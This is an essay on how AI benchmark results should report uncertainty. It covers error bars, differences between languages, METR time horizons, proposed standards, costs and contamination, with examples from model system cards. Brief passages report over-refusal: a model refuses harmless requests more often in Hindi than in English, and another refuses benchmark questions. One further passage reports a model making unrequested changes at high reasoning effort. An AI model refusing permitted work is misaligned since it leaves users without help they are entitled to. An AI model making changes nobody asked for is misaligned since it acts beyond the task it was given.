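To judge whether groups really differ, an evaluator can compare the spread of their scores with the spread expected from luck. In the 20-group example, luck alone gives a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. If the observed standard deviation is also 6.5, there is no sign of real differences. If it is 12, the estimated standard deviation of the true accuracies is √(12² − 6.5²), or about 10 points, and the average describes many groups poorly.

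Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026), in *DEPART*, looked for real differences in another way, by checking whether seven open-weight models scored poorly in the same languages. They measured agreement between the models' rankings of the languages with Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. It ranged from 0.31 to 0.91 across benchmarks, with a median of about 0.75. The average score rose from 0.42 for the languages with the least digital text to 0.70 for those with the most. All ten comparisons between the five resource levels remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. In a hierarchical model, the typical language deviated from the average by 8 to 9 points.

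Random errors in individual models would not produce this much agreement. But all the models answered the same translated questions, so a bad translation could lower every model's score in the same language. The agreement is therefore strong evidence that the gaps are systematic, but weaker evidence that the models alone cause them.

A comparison that is fair overall can also be unfair within groups. Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, trained small open models on solutions that shared either a method or a topic with the problems they were tested on. Sharing a method beat sharing a topic by 10.8 points on average, but the advantage ranged from 5.6 to 19.5 points across four kinds of problem. Differences in quality between the sets of training problems cancelled out in the overall comparison, because each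 set was used equally often on both sides, but not within a single kind of problem. Goudarzi and colleagues therefore decline to conclude that some methods transfer better than others.

The spread between groups can differ from one part of a benchmark to another. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026), the open model Gemma 3 27B scored 98.6 ± 0.6 on the languages with the most resources and 66.7 ± 22.1 on those with the fewest. If the ± figures are standard deviations between languages, as seems likely, the first average describes each of its languages well, while the second combines languages that the model handles well with others where it does no better than chance (50% on this test).

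Averaging over runs makes sense partly because nobody can know beforehand which run will go badly. But users know which language they are writing in, so evaluators should report real differences between languages as separate results, not as an error bar around the average.

An overall error bar does not show how much results differ between subgroups. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 0.41% of harmless requests in a test in seven languages, with a margin of ±0.05 percentage points. The rate was 0.21% in English and 0.94% in Hindi, and only Arabic and Korean fell within the overall margin. Anthropic called the variation minor and left out the error bars for individual languages. If the overall margin is a 95% interval and each language had an equal number of independent requests, the margins would be about ±0.10 points for English and ±0.20 for Hindi, so the difference between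 the two rates is very unlikely to be noise.

Treating the seven languages as a random sample of all languages would widen the 95% interval for the average to about 0.41% ± 0.23. That interval would be relevant to a claim about languages Anthropic hadn't tested, if the seven were a fair sample of them. It still wouldn't include the rate for Hindi or explain why Hindi speakers should expect more than four times as many refusals as English speakers.

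## What a benchmark report for a frontier model should state

Anthropic's refusal test had a margin of error, but many scores for frontier models, the most capable ones of their time, have none. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 1, 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a table that compares the new model with three others on more than a dozen tests. Most of Anthropic's figures are averages over five trials, but none has an error bar, and the best score in each row is in bold. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 programming problems, Claude Opus 5 has the best score, 89.5%, against 89.1% for Fable 5.1, a difference of about one problem per run.

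### Error bars in current use

Later in the card, Anthropic gives standard errors for two tests of AI agents. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% over 15 attempts per task. Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 60.9% over 10. Anthropic puts the standard errors at 1.6 to 2 points, which is what the usual formula gives if every attempt counts as a separate question:

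Fable 5.1: √(0.558 × 0.442 / 990) = 1.6 points

Mythos 5.1: √(0.609 × 0.391 / 660) = 1.9 points

A standard error that treats 15 attempts at one task as 15 independent tasks tends to be too small for a claim about new tasks and too large for a claim about rerunning the same tasks, as Zhou found with coding problems.

On Terminal-Bench-Science, with 70 tasks and 700 attempts, the same formula would give Fable 5.1 a standard error of 1.9 points. Anthropic reports 3.5 to 4.5 points, which is plausible if the calculation treated each task as one unit. Anthropic attributes the larger figure to the tasks, two-thirds of which any given model solves either at least 80% or at most 20% of the time. A change of formula may explain as much of the difference. If success rates vary as widely between tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0, its standard error should also be about 4 points. Even with the smaller figure,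 Fable 5.1's 3.5-point lead over Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is only 1.6 times the standard error of the gap.

The card's section on model welfare labels its error bars more clearly, as 95% confidence intervals. One of them is for the share of conversations in which the model's tone was neutral. On Anthropic's chat site, that share was 74.5% in a sample of roughly 20,000 conversations, so the interval should be only about ±0.6 points. The clearest labels are therefore on a result that sampling noise hardly affects.

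Anthropic also reports some variation without error bars. FrontierSWE v2, a benchmark by the firm Proximal, has 34 programming and research tasks that can take an agent close to 20 hours each. The card gives Fable 5.1's mean score (0.57), its median task score (0.56, against 0.41 for the older Fable 5), the share of attempts that failed outright (5%, against 8%) and the share that scored above 0.8 (38%). A user can learn more about a day's work with the agent from these figures than from a standard error. For FrontierCode, another programming test, Anthropic charts the score at each level of reasoning effort. A single score at maximum effort would not have shown that Fable 5.1 did best at medium effort. At higher levels it did worse because it made more unrequested changes, which the grader counts as failures.

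Other organisations' reporting varies just as much. The computer scientist Ian Arawjo, in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, found that most error bars from AI developers show one standard error on either side of the score, often without a label. Google DeepMind reported a mathematics system's accuracy this way. On Scale AI's leaderboard, the margins are labelled only as a "range". One of Anthropic's charts has error bars from "bootstrap sampling within problems", with no confidence level. That description suggests the bars cover random variation in the answers but not in the choice of problems.

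Artificial Analysis gives intervals for some results but not others. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* puts the model first on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, with a score of 65 and no interval. The firm's leaderboard for building 3D scenes does include 95% intervals. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026), Fable 5.2 scored 1,271 on 55 tasks, with an interval of 1,246 to 1,297. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 1,204, with an interval of 1,176 to 1,232, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1,202. On the usual Elo scale, Fable's 67-point lead over Sonnet means winning about 60% of comparisons, while Sonnet's two-point lead over Opus means winning 50.3%. The intervals help readers take the first gap seriously and disregard the second.

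Academic papers do not set a much better example. Arawjo cites a finding that 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran a statistical test. Among the AI evaluation reports he looked at, he found 95% error bars only in those from METR, a nonprofit that tests what frontier models can do.

### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which expresses ability as a length of time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers first estimate how long a human expert needs for each task. They then fit a curve for each AI agent that predicts its chance of success from that time. The curve has the logistic form

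p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ L)))

where L is the human time for the task and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When L equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The horizon for any other success rate follows from the same curve. If h is 8 hours and β is 0.6, for example, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 1.6 hours. A horizon of 8 hours does not mean that the agent works for 8 hours, or that it can be relied on for a day's work.

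4o4-ai's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a summary of a METR note, reports about 230 tasks in around 80 families of similar tasks, with each model typically attempting each task eight times. The note itself, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a family of one, not 16 times.

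METR computes the interval with a three-level bootstrap. It draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within each family drawn, then attempts at each task drawn. It then recalculates the weights, refits the curve and records the horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the horizons form the interval. Drawing whole families accounts for the chance that a different set of families would have suited the model better or worse, which resampling only individual attempts could not do.

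In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. With the larger set, the upper limit of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. METR calls the new intervals "still very wide".

The blog post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* explains why 228 tasks are not enough. Tasks that a model almost always solves reveal little about where its success rate drops to 50%. In a logistic fit, a task's information about the horizon h is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% and about 0.05 at 95%. For a strong model, the estimate therefore depends mostly on the few longest tasks. The upper limit is further from the estimate than the lower one because many tasks can rule out a very short horizon, but few are long enough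 to rule out a very long one.

The interval does not cover some errors. METR does not resample the human times, so if experts would normally need a third less time than METR estimated, every horizon would be 50% too long and the intervals would not reflect it. The horizons also depend on the fitting method. According to 4o4-ai, METR lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% when it corrected one penalty in the fit. METR also bootstraps each model separately, so readers cannot calculate the interval for the difference between two models from their individual intervals, even though the models attempted many of the same tasks.

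METR cannot measure every model. Poleg, in *The Task Horizon*, charts 26 models from METR's results file, the newest dating from April 2026. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) published a judgement in words in November, calling the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". The judgement rests mainly on one task (training a small language model quickly on a limited budget) and on information from Anthropic, which also had the chance to edit the text. Most of the uncertainty is about how far to trust one task and a company's own account, so an interval would be out of place, and METR was right to name its evidence.

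### Proposed standards

In January 2026, the US agency NIST posted *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, announcing an initial public draft of guidance called NIST AI 800-2 and inviting comments until the end of March. The draft covers the whole testing process, from choosing objectives and benchmarks to running the tests and analysing and reporting the results. It is voluntary and aimed mainly at technical staff who evaluate AI systems. NIST asked readers which of the practices were already established and which were only emerging.

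In September 2026, *SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026) proposed a more specific method and reporting standard for language models that do software engineering. It asks for three results: quality (the expected score), stability (how much the score varies between runs) and estimation uncertainty (how precisely the test has measured them). By default, these are the mean, the standard deviation and a 95% confidence interval. The standard also calls for the exact model version, settings, prompts, date, number of runs, stopping rule and number of tokens used.

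Ortin has the evaluator choose a minimum number of runs, a maximum width for the interval and a budget, then repeat the test until the interval is narrow enough or the money runs out. He tried this with two models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, using a minimum of 30 runs and a maximum width of one percentage point.

| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 93.4% | 82.4% |
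| Standard deviation between runs | 1.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Runs needed | 30 | 67 |
| 95% interval for the mean | 92.9% to 93.8% | 81.9% to 82.9% |

The rule saved money on the steadier model, which had met the target by the minimum of 30 runs. The rule has a small statistical flaw, because scores that are similar by chance make the interval look narrow and end the test early. The minimum number of runs limits this problem. Ortin recommends judging the stopping rule and the interval's hit rate together.

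A larger limitation is that these intervals apply only to the same 164 problems, as Ortin states. His figures are enough to estimate the interval for new problems of the same kind. For Qwen, the total variance of a single answer is 0.824 × 0.176, or 0.145. Luck accounts for 164 × 0.0204², or 0.068, which leaves 0.077 for differences between problems. The standard error from the choice of problems is √(0.077/164), or 2.2 points, so the interval would be about ±4.2 points instead of ±0.5. More runs would not narrow it. Gemini's lead of 11 points is still clear with the wider interval, but a lead of 2 points might satisfy the stopping rule and still be weak evidence of which model programs better.

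### Saying what an interval leaves out

A benchmark report can prevent readers from misreading its error bars by saying in one sentence which sources of variation they leave out. Goudarzi and colleagues, who trained small models on different kinds of mathematics problem, write that their intervals "do not incorporate training-seed variability" and apply only to the models they had trained. They also report the results for each seed separately, which gives readers some evidence about the variability the intervals omit. In their main experiment, training on problems with a shared method had an advantage in all 15 combinations of model and seed.

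Cheng (2026), in *Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion*, reports different kinds of error in different tables and labels each one. One version of his model averaged 32.4% on the 500 problems in MATH500, with a standard deviation of 1.17 over eight sampling seeds. The same model solved 53.8% of the problems at least once in eight attempts, with a standard error of 2.24 from resampling the problems. Both error figures appear in brackets, so without the labels a reader would naturally compare them, although they measure different things.

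The label should also give the number of runs. At 32 steps on the school mathematics test GSM8K, one of Cheng's tables shows an average of 66.68% with a standard deviation of 0.05 points, from only two seeds. Another table, for what appear to be the same settings, shows 65.71% and 0.69 points. Two runs can easily score close together by chance, so a tiny standard deviation from two runs is almost no evidence of stability.

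### A specimen table

The table below is an invented example for two models, Kestrel and its predecessor Heron. Each answered 1,000 unrelated multiple-choice questions five times with a published prompt, and once with each of nine other wordings of that prompt. A fifth of the questions were in Swahili, and the evaluator named these as a subgroup before the test. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Average score | 95% interval for similar new questions | Standard deviation between runs | Lowest and highest of ten wordings | Swahili, 200 questions (95% interval) | Gain over Heron (95% interval) |
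|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kestrel | 74.0% | 71.7–76.3% | 0.8 points | 71.5–76.1% | 61% (55–67%) | 4.0 points (2.0–6.0) |
| Heron | 70.0% | 67.6–72.4% | 0.9 points | 68.1–71.8% | 63% (57–69%) | – |

The average score measures how well each model did on this test with the published prompt. The interval beside it gives a range for how well the model would probably do on other questions the same people might have written. Someone who plans to rerun the test needs the standard deviation between runs. A sixth run of Kestrel should score within about 2.4 points of 74.0%, according to the formula for a prediction interval.

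The range over wordings is for developers, whose prompts will differ from the evaluator's. Kestrel scores 2 points lower than Heron in the Swahili column, so the overall improvement may not have reached Swahili speakers, although 200 questions are too few to tell whether Kestrel is really worse in Swahili. The last column shows whether Kestrel is better than Heron overall. Its interval excludes zero, even though the models' separate intervals overlap, because it is paired.

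A note under the table would complete it: "The intervals account for the choice of questions and random variation in a model's answers, but not for the effects of using other prompts or graders, or of questions that a model may have seen in training."

### The cost of repeated runs

Kestrel's row required 14 runs, and running a frontier model as an agent is expensive. Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort costs $26.54 and takes 44 minutes per task on its index. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $40 per million output tokens, so the 275 million tokens the model wrote over the whole index cost $11,000, excluding input. Nine more evaluations would add at least $99,000 for one model at one setting.

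Cost is a good reason not to require ten runs of every evaluation, but a report should still include the confidence interval over questions, which an evaluator can calculate from the scores of a single run. The evaluator can also calculate a paired interval for the gap between two models from one run of each, provided that both models' answers were kept.

Adding tasks is often a better use of money than repeating attempts. One attempt at each of the 70 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science would give Fable 5.1's score a standard error of √(0.526 × 0.474/70), or 6.0 points. Ten attempts at each task reduced it to between 3.5 and 4.5 points. One attempt at each of 140 similar tasks would give a standard error of 4.2 points with a fifth as many attempts. Writing good tasks also costs money, especially if experts must first spend a day on each, as with METR's longest tasks. Repeated attempts make more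 sense when tasks are scarce or when the claim is about reliability.

### When gaps are much larger than the noise

Frontier models are improving so fast that their progress can be clear without error bars. On Humanity's Last Exam, no model reached 10% in the paper that introduced the test in January 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. The newer model had tools such as web search, but tools account for little of the rise, since Fable 5.1 scored 60.9% without them and 65.0% with them. The test has about 2,500 questions, so the standard error of each score is at most about 1 point, which is far smaller than the rise.

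Most readers, though, choose between current models, whose scores are much closer than those of models from early 2025 and late 2026. Anthropic reports scores with tools of 65.0% for Fable 5.1, 63.8% for Fable 5 and 63.6% for Opus 5. If we treat the scores as coming from separate samples of questions, the standard error of Fable 5.1's lead over each of the others is about 1.3 points, roughly the size of the lead. The published totals therefore can't separate the models, though a paired comparison might. The later rise from 65.0% to 74.2% is about seven standard errors, which is large enough to be clear without a paired comparison.

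Fast progress also doesn't help when a score is compared with a fixed limit. If a company has promised extra safeguards once a model succeeds on half of a set of dangerous tasks, it cannot safely conclude that a model scoring 46% on 50 tasks is below the limit, because the interval runs from roughly 32% to 60%. This is true however much worse last year's model was.

### Whether more numbers confuse readers

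Error bars can do harm because people misread them. Suppose two models have equal, independent standard errors. If bars of one standard error just touch, the p-value for the gap is about 0.16, so chance could easily explain it. If 95% intervals just touch, the p-value is about 0.006, which is strong evidence of a difference. Readers who use touching bars as their test will therefore be too confident with standard-error bars and too cautious with 95% intervals. Arawjo prefers 95% intervals because overconfidence is the more dangerous mistake. He also suggests bars that fade out gradually, since a 2014 study found that readers draw more accurate conclusions from them.

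Six columns of figures are also too many for a news story or a launch announcement. A sensible compromise is for the announcement to print one score and one labelled 95% interval, give an interval for the difference in scores wherever it claims that one model beats another, and leave the rest to the system card. If it leaves out all uncertainty, readers have to guess whether 65.0% is really better than 63.8%.

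Companies have a reason to prefer narrow error bars, much as software developers who gave narrow ranges in their effort estimates looked more competent to their managers. A standard that specifies the type of interval in advance would stop a company from halving its error bars just by switching from 95% intervals to standard errors.

### When a larger error lies elsewhere

The most serious objection to reporting an interval is that it can make a bad measurement look scientific. In June 2026, the ArXivMath benchmark drew 49 problems from that month's research papers. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 91.33% on them without tools, but its training data also runs to June 2026, and Anthropic warns that it may include some of the papers' abstracts. If the model solved five of the problems only because it had seen the answers, its score without them would have been about 81%. That error of about 10 points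 is larger than the ±8 points that the usual formula gives for 49 questions.

Faulty questions cause similar errors. Before using a test of 71 physics research problems, Anthropic had experts correct 31 problem statements that reviewers had flagged as ambiguous, incomplete or mistyped. On another test, it found that hidden checks written for one particular solution had rejected equally valid ones.

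The way a benchmark scores refusals can change a model's ranking. Claude Fable 5 refused some benchmark questions because of its safeguards, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer them in its place. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when testers counted these substitute answers, but much lower when they counted refusals as failures. On Humanity's Last Exam, it refused 9% of the questions and scored 53% in Artificial Analysis's test. Anthropic's own figures are 57.8% without tools and 63.8% with them. An interval of about ±2 points for the choice of questions would not cover the gap between any two of these scores.

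These problems are a reason to distrust a narrow interval on its own, but not to prefer a bare score. A score of 91.33% looks more exact than 91% ± 8 but has the same leakage problem. It is better to report the known problems beside the interval and quantify them where possible. For example, an evaluator can give the score with and without suspect questions, or with refusals counted both ways. If those scores differ by 10 points and the interval is ±2, the scoring rule matters more than the sample, and money is better spent on improving the questions than on more runs.

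### Matching the figures to the claim

Every score should come with the number of questions, the number of runs, the exact set-up and a labelled 95% interval over questions or groups of questions. None of this requires another run. The table lists additional work worth doing, depending on what the evaluator wants to claim.

| Claim | Worth the cost | Usually not worth it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models have improved greatly since early 2025 | Scores from the same version of the test, under the same rules | Repeated runs |
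| This model beats its closest rival at this kind of work | A paired interval over many varied tasks | Many attempts at a few tasks |
| This agent can do a recurring job unattended | Repeated attempts at each task, with the share that always succeed | A very precise average |
| Developers can expect about this score | Several prompts and, for agents, several harnesses | New training seeds |
| The model works as well in Swahili as in English | Enough questions in both languages, with an interval for the gap | More runs of the combined test |
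| The model is below a danger limit | An upper bound on its success rate, using the strongest prompt and harness found | The average over ordinary prompts |
| A new training method works | Several models trained from different seeds | Many runs of one model |

The last row is the hardest for frontier laboratories to report, because they can rarely afford to train a leading model twice. A laboratory that credits a gain to a new technique can instead train smaller models with several seeds, publish the spread of their results, and state that it trained the large model only once.
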